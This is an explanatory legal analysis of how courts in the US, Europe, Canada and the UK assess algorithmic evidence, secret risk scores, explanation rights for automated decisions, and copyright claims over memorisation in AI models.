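The arithmetic supports the court. Suppose a programming mistake spoils the result for one DNA mixture in 1,000. The program would still have about a 74% chance of passing a test of 300 mixtures without an error. Someone who reads the code might find the mistake, and could then check whether it affects the defendant's sample. But a reader can also miss mistakes in 170,000 lines of code, so the defence needs to be able to run the program as well.

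In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a face recognition search of surveillance images after an armed robbery found no match. Police in New York then ran another search, which produced Francisco Arteaga as a possible match, and two witnesses later picked out his photograph. The appeals court held that the defence was entitled to information about the search and the reliability of the software, even though the match had mainly served as a lead. This protection is important because a judge's reliability test covers only what a party offers as evidence.

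In a case like Arteaga's, the defence would learn less from the source code than from the error rates, the original and edited versions of the picture, and the full list of candidates, which might include somebody who lives next door to the scene of the robbery. A neural network's code mostly shows how many layers it has and what arithmetic they do, but what the network learned is in its weights. The defence would learn most by running the software on its own pictures. Bordt and colleagues want anyone who has to check a bank's model to have the same kind of access.

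Draft Rule 707 would not guarantee any of this. In its note, the committee only tells judges to consider whether the other side and independent evaluators have access to the system, for instance through "meaningfully available research licenses". It also wants the other side to get information comparable to what a human expert would have to disclose. A judge could refuse to admit a match because the vendor had denied access, which might persuade vendors who want to keep selling to the police to grant it. But access helps little unless the defendant can pay someone to examine the system.

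### Draft rules in Ontario and advice in England

*Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) describes draft rules written by a committee under Justice Peter Lauwers of Ontario's Court of Appeal. If a party acknowledges that AI produced its evidence, the judge may require the party to identify the system, the training data, the inputs and the prompts, and to prove that the output is valid and reliable. The committee is especially concerned about unrepresentative samples and about discrimination that the province's human rights code prohibits. Lauwers expected a revised text in November 2026.

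Prompts, the instructions a user types into an AI system, caused the most difficulty. Lauwers gives the example of asking a system to compare an employee's productivity with that of colleagues, and then asking it to compare the employee's lack of productivity. The second prompt makes a harsher assessment more likely, even though the records are the same. But prompts can reveal a lawyer's strategy, and legal privilege arguably protects them. The draft therefore allows a party to keep its prompts secret, but the judge may then exclude the evidence because nobody can tell how far the prompts distorted it.

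This is a good compromise, and it would also work for the face match. The still the detective submitted is equivalent to a prompt, and brightening or sharpening it can change the result. Police should have less reason to keep the still secret than a lawyer has to keep a prompt secret.

In England, the recent advice concerns human experts who use AI. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reports a speech to expert witnesses by Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, a High Court judge. Smith urged experts to start disclosing their AI use immediately and warned them to expect searching questions in cross-examination if they did not. A working group of the Civil Justice Council, which she co-chaired, had just recommended a rule requiring experts to disclose when AI had produced or informed a significant part of their report.

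In *Cornwall Council v M* (2026), an independent social worker had used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to help write an assessment of a parent and of relatives who might care for the children. The judge found that AI had influenced a significant part of the social worker's work, and could not give the evidence considerable weight. A rule like the American draft, which covers AI output offered without an expert, would not have applied, because the social worker was an expert and was available for questioning.

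Smith expects the declaration to describe the expert's method and confirm that AI was appropriate for the task, but to name the tool only in exceptional cases. That may be enough if an expert used AI to tidy up the wording, but it would be inadequate for a face match, because each version of a program has its own error rate, and nobody can look it up without the program's name. Ontario's draft is better on this point.

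The two approaches also address different failures. Ontario's rule helps a judge find out whether a system's output is reliable. Smith was more worried about experts who hand over their judgment to an AI system and lose their independence. An expert could do that even with an accurate system, and a validation study would not reveal it.

### Help for the judge

Under all these rules, a judge who may have no technical training has to choose between the two sides' experts. Federal judges can appoint their own expert under Rule 706. The expert gives the findings to both sides, and either side can call the expert as a witness and cross-examine them. In civil cases the parties usually pay the expert in shares set by the judge, and in criminal cases the expert is paid from public funds. Judges have rarely used this power, partly because they expect the parties to produce the evidence.

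Face recognition is a good use for a court-appointed expert. Under a protective order, the expert could run the software on several hundred pictures from similar cameras and report how often it matched the wrong person. The vendor would not have to give its program to the defence, and a defendant without money would get a test that neither the prosecution nor the vendor designed. Jurors may assume the court's expert must be right, but the judge can reduce that risk by not telling them who appointed the expert. The defence still needs enough information to challenge the test.

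Judges also need to know enough to recognise when they need such help. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026) reports a survey which found that most federal judges have not been offered any training in AI, and that 38% use AI at least weekly outside work. Using a chatbot may make a judge more alert to invented answers, but it does not teach the judge to ask how large the database was.

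Baker and Hobart's chapter in the federal judges' scientific evidence manual fills part of this gap. A judge can read it before a hearing without depending on either side, and asking about both kinds of error, as it advises, is the right way to begin with the face match. But its guidance is general and not binding. It also makes a mistake about network layers, and a judge who repeated that mistake in a ruling might exclude a system for a defect the system does not have.

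Training would be more useful if it included practice. Judges could assess the same face match twice, once as the result of a search of 100,000 photographs and once as a single comparison with a suspect the police had already caught. Judges who gave the match the same weight both times would need more training.

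## How courts decide whether a person was given an adequate explanation

When an agency cuts someone's benefits or a bank refuses someone a loan because of a computer's calculation, the question is whether that person learned enough to object. In the United States, people who object to a government decision usually rely on the Constitution, which forbids government to take away liberty or property without due process of law. European courts have relied on human rights and data protection law.

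To object effectively, a person has to understand why the decision went against her. She also needs to be able to check the calculation, or have somebody check it for her. An explanation can meet one of these needs without meeting the other, and courts have differed over which one they protect.

### A secret score at sentencing

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and using a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with Loomis's scores from COMPAS, the commercial risk tool that Rudin criticises. The three scores, each on a scale of one to ten, put him at high risk of reoffending. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history on supervision and the scores. The two sentences totalled six years in confinement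 and five under supervision.

Loomis appealed. COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, treated the weights as a trade secret, so he could not find out how the program had turned his record into a score. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence anyway in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The report listed 21 questions and answers about his record, including his 12 previous arrests, and he could have corrected any wrong answers. He could also have argued that other facts made the scores misleading. The sentencing judge had seen the same report he had.

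The court did restrict how judges use the scores. They may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and a score may not be the decisive factor in whether an offender can safely live in the community. Any report that contains COMPAS scores must also give the judge four warnings:

- Northpointe has kept the weights and the scoring method secret
- nobody has yet completed a study of how well the scores work for people in Wisconsin
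- some studies have questioned whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk
- such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change

The point about both sides having the same report is weak. It would reassure a defendant who feared that the judge knew something he didn't, but neither Loomis nor the judge knew how COMPAS worked, so Loomis could not criticise the method and the judge could not evaluate it. They could have caught a wrong number of arrests by checking the list of answers, but nobody in the courtroom could have discovered it if COMPAS gave each arrest twice the weight it deserved.

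The warnings don't solve this problem either, because a judge who reads them knows to be careful but not whether this defendant's score is too high or too low, or by how much. The second warning is the most useful because it identifies a gap that the state could fill with a study. One justice of the Wisconsin Supreme Court regretted that the court had refused to let Northpointe file a brief, since most judges are generalists and need help with such material.

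The justices accepted the sentencing judge's statement that he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores. Much of their reasoning depends on this statement, which nobody could test.

### Teachers' scores that nobody could check

The Houston school district scored teachers with EVAAS, a program owned by the software company SAS, and a teacher could lose her job over a low score. EVAAS compares the progress of a teacher's students in standardised tests with the state average, then divides the difference by its standard error, a measure of how much chance could have affected it. The school board classed teachers who scored −2 or lower as ineffective and aimed to keep no more than 15% of them.

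The district gave teachers a general description of the method, a guide to reading the results, and a list of the students linked to each teacher. SAS would not reveal its formulas and code to the teachers or even to the district, and the district never checked the scores. An expert working for the teachers had far more access than any individual teacher and still could not reproduce the scores.

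In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a judge of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas refused to dismiss the teachers' due process claim. He relied on an older case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests after their urine samples had been destroyed. An appeals court had ruled that the controllers were entitled to test the samples themselves and that a description of the laboratory's methods was not enough. The Houston teachers were in the same position because they knew roughly how EVAAS, the system that scored them, worked but could not find out whether their scores were correct.

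The district had also told teachers that it could not correct a single score without rerunning the whole analysis, which would cost money and might change everyone else's scores. The judge concluded that if one wrong score can affect all the others, a teacher needs the data behind every score to be sure of her own.

The teachers lost their other claims, including that EVAAS was too unreliable to be a rational way of judging teachers. The judge wrote that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools", and one of the teachers' own experts had accepted that the scores were correlated with how much students learned. The judge used "accurate" to mean only that SAS had calculated a score correctly from the right data by its own method. His ruling would therefore let a district dismiss teachers on a crude measure, provided the teachers could check the calculation. This makes some sense, even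 if it sounds perverse, because a judge is better placed to decide whether someone had a chance to find a mistake than to choose the best measure of teaching.

The judge let SAS keep its algorithm secret, but wrote that when a public body bases employment decisions on an algorithm that must stay secret, the remedy is to overturn the policy. The Houston school district settled in October 2017, agreeing not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that they could not independently test or challenge, according to a union press release reprinted by Ravitch (2017). The American Federation of Teachers said this ended the practice in Houston, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

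### A benefits formula that people could read

Secrecy was only one of the problems with Idaho's care budgets. The state sets a yearly budget for each of several thousand adults with developmental disabilities who live outside institutions. An assessor fills in a form about each person's needs, and a program converts the answers into a dollar amount. For one woman, the program started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and continued in the same way through the form. This model is interpretable because anyone who has the list of amounts can check the sum.

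Idaho at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret, according to *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans* by the ACLU of Idaho, which represented about 4,000 people whose budgets the program set. The state later agreed to let participants and the public inspect the formula. But in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the US District Court for the District of Idaho found serious faults that nobody could have seen by reading the formula.

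Officials had started with 3,512 records but could use only 733 to build the program. One record listed a budget of $24 million. The state's own staff estimated that the program set too low a budget for 10% to 15% of participants. They knew that it needed recalculating every year but had not recalculated it. Until the state abolished the option, participants could ask for a person to reconsider the program's figure, and 62% of the budgets reconsidered were raised. That is evidence of a problem, but it is not an error rate for all budgets, because people who ask for reconsideration probably have stronger cases than most. The judge held that the program was unreliable enough to deprive people of their benefits arbitrarily, and ordered the state to plan improvements and regular tests.

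He also examined what participants needed to appeal, using the US Supreme Court's test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Under that test, a court weighs the person's interest, the risk of a mistake and how much an extra safeguard would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost of that safeguard.

Part of the budget depended on a scoring booklet whose publisher feared losing money if people copied it. Participants could look at the questions and answers but not copy them, and the state kept the booklet out of appeal hearings. An assessor copied scores by hand from many pages onto worksheets, and a difference of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. The judge decided that participants must be able to show the relevant pages to the hearing officer. A protective order could stop people from sharing those pages further, so the publisher would have little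 to fear.

When a budget fell, the notice had to give the reason. The judge had already rejected two draft notices, and he rejected a third because it let the assessor tick a box stating that she had "observed or verified" a change without explaining how. For example, a man told that he had become better at dressing himself would need to know whether the assessor had watched him dress or relied on somebody else's comment in order to challenge the finding. The judge suggested adding a separate line for the source.

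A notice that a lawyer would find clear may still be useless to the person who receives it, especially if that person can't read it. Nearly 39% of participants had no legal guardian, and a coordinator who helped with appeals testified that none of her clients could manage an appeal alone. The judge ordered the state to plan how every participant would get help from a competent person before a cut took effect. None of the other courts discussed here went this far, but the problem is common.

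The dispute over secrecy resumed when Idaho adopted a new assessment. Lutz (2023) reported in *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit* that the state had to either give the assessment's manual to participants who asked for it in an appeal or find another vendor.

### A fraud model hidden from the court

The Dutch government used SyRI, short for *Systeem Risico Indicatie*, to look for benefit and tax fraud. It combined records from several public bodies. The law allowed it to use 17 categories of data, including records on work, tax and housing. SyRI gave points for suspicious patterns, and if someone's total passed a threshold, analysts reviewed the case and could send a risk report to the authorities, who decided whether to investigate. Nobody had to tell people that SyRI had processed their data or that a report on them existed, although they could ask to see the register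 of reports.

In The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the judges accepted that fighting fraud could justify combining records. But the government would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, even to the court. It described the model as a simple decision tree that the ministry had validated, but the judges said they could not verify this. They also saw a danger of discrimination, because the government had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts and nobody outside the government could check whether the model added to that danger. They held that the law violated the right to private life and had no binding effect.

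The government worried that people would change their behaviour if they knew the indicators. This was reasonable, since an earlier Dutch project had used water consumption to check who really lived at an address, and anyone who knew this could have left a tap running. But the worry does not explain why a court or an independent examiner couldn't see the model, or why the government withheld the validation results. The judges left room for a compromise, such as showing the model only to a court or examiner, when they wrote that other legal safeguards might make up for the secrecy.

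Loomis lost and the others won, partly because less depended on the score in his case. The Wisconsin justices believed Loomis's judge had other sufficient reasons for the sentence. Houston's board had made low scores a ground for getting rid of teachers, and in Idaho the program set the budget unless somebody appealed. SyRI fits this pattern less well because a risk report alone did not take away anyone's benefits. The Hague judges objected to how the system affected people's privacy before any official had decided anything.

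### The dispute over a European right to an explanation

A refused applicant in the EU can use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies to private companies as well as public bodies. Under Article 22, nobody has to accept a decision that a computer makes without human involvement if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation or based on the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person may ask for a human to intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision.

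Article 15 entitles people to see the data an organisation holds about them. If the organisation makes automated decisions of this kind, it must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". Neither article mentions an explanation of an individual decision. That appears only in recital 71, which is part of the GDPR's introduction and does not create rights by itself.

In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that the regulation entitled people only to a general description of how a system works. They pointed out that legislators had considered putting a right to an explanation in the binding text but left it out. They also noted that companies must provide the same "meaningful information" when they collect data, before there is any decision to explain.

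Selbst and Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, also in 2017, that information is meaningful only if it helps the person do something, such as contest a decision. They also doubted that a general description differs much from an explanation of one result. Someone who knows how a points table works and what data the bank holds about her can work out why she was refused. But no description of a large neural network that is short enough to read would let her do the same.

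The Court of Justice of the European Union, which has the final say on what EU law means, has now largely settled the dispute, though it first had to determine who had made the decision.

### Whose decision is a credit score?

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that lenders use. A man who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated his score. It was unclear whether Article 22 covered the agency, because SCHUFA had only supplied the score and the lender had refused the loan. If the score was not a decision, the applicant could end up with no explanation, because the agency would not have to give him one and the lender would not know how the score was calculated.

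In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, notes that the judges relied on the German court's description of lenders refusing nearly everyone whose score was too low. Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, explains that the credit agency, and not just the lender, now has duties under Article 22 of the GDPR.

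An applicant may have trouble proving that her lender drew strongly on a score, because the lender can say that a loan officer considered the whole file. The best evidence would be the share of low-scoring applicants the lender approved. She doesn't have that figure, but a supervisory authority can demand it. If loan officers approve only 1% of these applicants, the score effectively determines the outcome.

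### What counts as an explanation

In the next case, a mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet showed that she could not be relied on to pay. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain facts about her equal weight, and sent her a score indicating very good credit. An Austrian court ruled that this was not enough, but CK still got nothing more, and a Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what she was entitled to.

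An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted CK to receive the formula, the value assigned to each fact about her, and the ranges within which different facts got the same value. To let her check that this information was genuine, the expert also wanted her to see a list of scores that the company had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that Article 15 of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated process worked and of its result. The company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", concisely and in a form that is easy to understand, so that the person can tell which of their data it used and how. The company has this duty even if its system is complicated.

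It would not have been enough to send CK a formula or a detailed account of every step. The right exists so that people can contest decisions, and a customer can't contest a calculation she doesn't understand. The judges suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, a solution that Wachter and Mittelstadt had proposed with Chris Russell soon after arguing that the GDPR contained no right to an explanation.

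The judges were right that a formula alone would not have helped CK, but a short explanation can be easy to read and still hard to check. Dun & Bradstreet's explanation of the first score it sent CK was simple enough, but the operator had acted on a different result. The judges therefore required the company to explain how it had reached the result the operator used, and why that differed from the one it had sent her. CK noticed the contradiction only because the operator had refused her. A false explanation that matched the outcome would have been much harder for her to detect.

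### Trade secrets and the person's right to know

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrecy allowed it to withhold further information. Austrian law supported it, with a general rule against giving people access when that would reveal a business secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not permit such a rule. A company that wants to protect a secret must hand the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs both sides' interests in that case and decides how much the person may see, though it should not withhold everything.

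This is a better solution than Wisconsin's because someone other than the company examines the secret. It could also meet CK's need for verification. The Vienna court's expert could run the calculation privately and report whether the company's explanation was true, while CK received only the short version. A statement such as "you would have passed if you had lived at your address for two more years" reveals very little of a formula, so a company will rarely have a good reason to withhold it.

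But the judges did not list what a company may keep secret, so courts in different countries may weigh the competing interests differently. The official who weighs them also needs the skill to understand the material, or the money to hire someone who can.

American courts have no single rule on this. Loomis had to accept the secrecy, though the court required warnings about the risk score. Houston's teachers did not get the code, but the district could not dismiss them without a way to check their scores. The Idaho judge let people see only the pages they needed. His solution is the closest to the European one, except that in Idaho the affected person sees the protected material herself.

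### The AI Act and the planned changes to the GDPR

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people whom Article 22 of the GDPR may not cover. It applies when a deployer, the body using the AI system, bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, even if a human makes the final decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She may then ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

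Article 86 may be of little use to a refused borrower, because Górski is probably right that the Consumer Credit Directive takes precedence over it. That directive's rules have applied since 20 November 2026. Article 86 could matter more to a job applicant rejected after a program ranked the candidates.

Under the Act's original timetable, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. But the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, postpones the main duties for high-risk systems of this kind, and the rules that define such systems, to December 2027. A deployer could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until then. The opposing argument is that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of uses and is not itself postponed. Courts will have to decide which reading is right.

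The same package, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would change the GDPR. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as an attempt to cut businesses' compliance costs. The proposal would make clear that a company can treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. It would also let organisations refuse access requests from people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. A bank might use such a rule against an applicant who wants evidence for a lawsuit, although the right exists partly so that people can contest automated decisions.

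These changes have not passed, so the present Articles 15 and 22 still apply. Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that talks with the European Parliament come next. Its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to the *Data Privacy Ranking* by the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS.

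### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Due process binds only government, so an American turned down by a private bank has to rely on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the regulation that implements it instead of the constitutional cases. The regulation requires the lender to give her the specific principal reasons for the denial. The lender may not say only that she failed to reach the required score or did not meet its internal standards. The official commentary suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help her.

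If a credit report contributed to a lender's refusal, the Fair Credit Reporting Act entitles the applicant to know which agency supplied the report, get a free copy and dispute mistakes. If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it.

Unlike Article 22, the American rules apply whether a program or a person made the decision, so an applicant doesn't have to prove that the lender drew strongly on a score. The rules also set a deadline and come with sample forms, so she gets an answer without asking a court what "meaningful" means. But she gets much less information, because the lender doesn't have to tell her what would have changed the result.

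The duty to give reasons is more secure than some of the official guidance on it. In circulars of 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that using a complex algorithm did not excuse vague or inaccurate reasons. An agency can withdraw such guidance without changing the law, and in May 2025 the Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents. An applicant is therefore safer relying on the statute, the regulation and its official commentary, all of which still require specific and accurate reasons. The Bureau's 2026 overhaul of the regulation dropped disparate impact but kept this duty.

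States have begun to add their own rights. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would have required users of high-risk systems to tell people they refused the principal reasons and how far the system had contributed, and to let them correct the data and appeal to a human. The legislature postponed it, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that takes effect in January 2027. The new law still requires a plain-language account of the system's role, and lets people correct data and ask for human review. California's rules on automated decisions also apply from January 2027 and include a right to ask about the logic, but they exclude much of the data that banks hold.

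### One applicant under five standards

In the earlier example, the lender refused an applicant with a low income and a past default because her score of 0.70 was above its limit of 0.50. She would have got the loan if her income had been higher or if she had never defaulted. For comparison, we assume here that the lender is a public body, so that the constitutional standards could apply to it too.

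| Standard | What she would receive | What she still could not tell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loomis | Her score, the answers behind it and a warning | How the model produced the score |
| US credit rules | A letter giving low income and a past default as the reasons | That changing either one would have been enough |
| Dun & Bradstreet | The data used, and a statement that changing either one would have led to approval | Whether the statement is true, unless an authority or court checks |
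| Houston | Enough material for her own expert to recalculate the score | Whether people with that score really default more often |
| K.W. v. Armstrong | A notice with reasons, the scoring material and regular tests of the model | Whether the people the lender refused would have repaid |

Which of these is adequate depends on what went wrong. If the default belongs to another woman with her name, she could discover the mistake under any of the five standards. In that case, the American letter is about as good as the longer European explanation, and probably quicker.

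Now suppose the default is real, but a programmer made a typing error. The lender's approved table gives people with both problems a score of 0.40, which would have got her the loan, but the software gives them 0.70. The letter would list the same two reasons, and they would be accurate. The European explanation would also be true, because the software would have approved her if she had an adequate income or no default, but neither explanation would show her the mistake. An expert who recalculated her score from the approved table would find it, and so would an authority that compared the table with the software.

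If the approved table lists 0.70, recalculating the score would only confirm that figure. Finding out whether people with both problems default that much more often than others means comparing the scores with what borrowers later did. Of the five standards, only the Idaho judge's requires such tests.

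## How courts have assessed language and image models

In November 2025, two courts ruled within a week of each other on whether a trained model contains copies of the works its developers trained it on. The Regional Court in Munich found that a language model (a neural network that produces text) did contain copies, while the High Court in London found that an image model did not. Copying a photograph or a song without permission usually infringes copyright, but learning a style from it does not, so both judgments depended partly on what the judges understood a model to be.

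### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from written prompts. Getty dropped its claim over the use of millions of its photographs in training because it had no evidence that anyone had trained the model in the UK. It also dropped its claim over generated pictures that resembled its photographs, because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced the disputed pictures. That claim had already narrowed to 17 photographs and about 200 generated pictures, according to Bird & Bird's *Stability AI defeats Getty Images copyright claims*, written by Stability's solicitors.

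In *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), the High Court took much of its technical account from a joint summary by the two expert witnesses, Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, for Getty and Thomas Brox of the University of Freiburg for Stability. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith asked for the summary near the end of the trial. Before the trial, she had asked the experts to list their disagreements, but the list mostly recorded further points of agreement.

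The experts explained that each training picture came with a caption. The training program added random noise to the picture and adjusted the weights so that the network became better at predicting the noise. The trained network can start from pure noise and remove it step by step to produce a new picture that fits the prompt. A single training picture has little influence on the weights because the adjustments from other pictures can offset its own. The weights change most in response to features that many pictures share, such as the look of a sunset.

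The experts also described an exception. If the same picture appears many times in the training data, the network may use some of its weights to memorise it and can then produce a near-identical copy. They cited a study that found memorised pictures with between 200 and 3,000 duplicates.

Brox also argued from file size that the weights cannot store all the training pictures. One of the training datasets takes up about 220 terabytes, while the weights of the early versions fit into 3.44 gigabytes. This argument is correct and easy for a judge to follow, but it does not show whether the model memorised a particular photograph. The dataset is about 64,000 times as large as the weights, which leaves room for roughly one picture in 64,000. In a collection of billions, that is still tens of thousands of pictures.

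### What the watermarks proved

Stable Diffusion sometimes drew a blurred "Getty Images" or "iStock" watermark across a new picture. This was the only kind of output Getty could show the judge, and Getty claimed that the watermarks infringed its trade marks. The experts agreed that the model had learned the mark because it was trained on many different photographs bearing it, without necessarily learning any of the photographs.

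Getty's solicitors and Farid tried to produce watermarks using captions from Getty's website, captions that ChatGPT had reworded, and invented prompts with phrases such as "news photo". The older versions of the model drew watermarks in response to all three kinds of prompt. About 2,600 attempts with the two newest versions produced none, although other experiments by Getty produced four. Brox called the main experiments "a proof of existence". They showed that the model could draw a watermark, but not how often it did so for ordinary users.

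Stability tested 1,000 prompts chosen at random from a public collection of prompts written by real users, and none of the four versions it tried produced a watermark. Both experts thought this sample was too small. By the rule of thumb for error-free tests, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% after 1,000 clean prompts. According to an article in evidence, Stability's official channels produced 2 million pictures a day, so a rate of 0.3% would mean 6,000 watermarked pictures daily.

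Smith did not accept that ordinary users typed Getty's captions as prompts. In a sample of 10,000 real prompts, only one, "a flower in the middle of the desert", matched a caption by five words or more. She gave more weight to Stability's own concessions and to pictures that real users had posted online, often with complaints about the watermark. She found it more likely than not that at least one person in the UK had received a watermarked image from the older versions of Stability's model, but she did not make the same finding for the two newest versions. Getty won part of its trade mark claim on this basis.

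Her approach is a good example for other cases about generated output. Either side can choose prompts that favour it, so a judge has to ask what the prompts represent before looking at the results.

### From the weights to the law

The remaining copyright claim concerned people in the UK who had downloaded the model. English law forbids businesses from importing an "article" that they know, or have reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". An imported article is an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that this covered Stable Diffusion because the developers had copied Getty's photographs onto their computers to train the model. It did not argue that the model contained the photographs.

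Smith agreed with Getty that an article can be intangible, such as a file on a cloud server. But she held that an article is an infringing copy only if it has contained a copy of the work at some point, even briefly. In an earlier case, a memory chip had counted as an infringing copy only while it held a copy. She concluded that the weights had never held a copy because they were "purely the product of the patterns and features" that the model had learned.

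That conclusion depended on what Getty had conceded. Smith had heard that such models can memorise pictures, but noted no evidence that this had happened with any of Getty's works. Her judgment therefore does not establish that image models never contain copies, although someone who read only her general statement that the model "does not store training data" could easily think so.

### GEMA v OpenAI

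GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine well-known German authors. It alleged, as Getty had not, that the models behind ChatGPT had memorised the lyrics. OpenAI replied that its models store no specific training data and only reflect patterns learned from the whole dataset, as Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports. OpenAI also argued that users were responsible for the output because they wrote the prompts.

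GEMA asked the chatbot for the words or the refrain of a named song and compared the answer with the original. Both sides accepted that OpenAI had used the lyrics in training. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI) on copyright*, the judges ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex. They relied on published computer science research for the general point that training data can become embedded in a model's weights and remain retrievable.

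OpenAI wanted GEMA to identify the specific data inside the model that made up each lyric, but the judges did not require this. According to the editors' headnotes summarising the judges' reasoning in LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), a court can establish memorisation by comparing the original with the output of a simple prompt. The memorised text is then a reproduction because it has a physical form and people can perceive it indirectly, in this case by asking the chatbot.

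The inference is strong because the prompts were short. If GEMA had typed in the first verse and asked for the second, OpenAI could have argued that the prompt supplied much of the answer. A song title supplies almost none of the lyrics, so they have to come from somewhere else. A test like this also has to be run with web search switched off, so that the chatbot can't look up the lyrics online.

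However, this comparison can only show memorisation, not rule it out. A chatbot that refuses to give the lyrics may still have memorised them, because the developer can add a filter that blocks the answer. A songwriter therefore cannot tell from a refusal whether the model's weights contain the lyrics.

This also affects the remedy. The judges ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI*. A filter would stop the output but leave the weights unchanged, so by the court's reasoning it would not end the storage. Getty, by contrast, dropped its claim about outputs after Stability blocked the prompts.

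German law allows some copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* that this exception covered the copies made to assemble the training data, but not the training of the model itself. The Munich judges also held OpenAI responsible for the output. According to Bar and Bench's *Law and ChatGPT*, which relied on a machine translation of the judgment, they found the company at least negligent because it had known about the risk of memorisation since 2021 or earlier.

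### Why the two courts differed

The most important difference between the two cases was the facts put before the courts. GEMA showed the judges nine song lyrics next to the chatbot's answers, while Getty did not claim that the model had memorised any of its photographs. If Getty had brought the same case in Munich, the judges would have had no pair of texts or pictures to compare, so they could not have found memorisation in the way they did for GEMA.

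The legal questions differed too. Smith had to interpret a provision about importing copies, because the training had taken place abroad. The Munich judges applied the basic right to control reproduction and considered whether the model contained the lyrics in a retrievable form. It is unclear what Smith would have decided about a model that had memorised a photograph. Getty would have had a much stronger argument, because her test was whether the article had ever contained a copy, and English law counts electronic storage in any medium as copying.

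Each court heard that a model learns general patterns and can also memorise individual works, so the explanations differed less than the outcomes suggest. Smith's experts put both points in a single document. In Munich, each side stressed one of them, and OpenAI's statement about patterns fairly described most training data but not these nine lyrics. Brox's argument from file size would have been even weaker in Munich, since nine song lyrics take up perhaps 20 kilobytes.

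Commentators still disagree about whether a model "contains" the lyrics it can reproduce. Nobody can read a lyric in the weights as they could in a text file. Förster (2026), a German law professor, reports that scholars are divided. Hofmann finds the core of the Munich judgment convincing, while Peukert objects that a model's parameters do not represent any particular work. The TechnoLlama blog post *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* criticises the word "storage" but accepts the result, because the model could reproduce the lyrics.

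The last position seems the most useful for a court. A compressed music file does not look like music either, but people call it a copy because a player can turn it back into the song. The parties can test whether a model can do the same with a particular work. Peukert's point is stronger when a model produces the lyric only once in thousands of attempts, or only when the prompt contains half of it. A judge will eventually have to decide how easily a model must produce a work to count as containing it.

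### Appeals and later rulings

Neither judgment is final. An appeal in the GEMA case is pending at Munich's Higher Regional Court. Getty's appeal was due before the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

The Munich Regional Court has since gone further in LG München I (2026), a judgment of 31 July apparently in GEMA's case against the music generator Suno. It ordered a developer not to copy several songs in the United States to train a music-generating model. Getty had abandoned its training claim because the training had not happened in the UK, so where a rights holder sues may now matter as much as its evidence.

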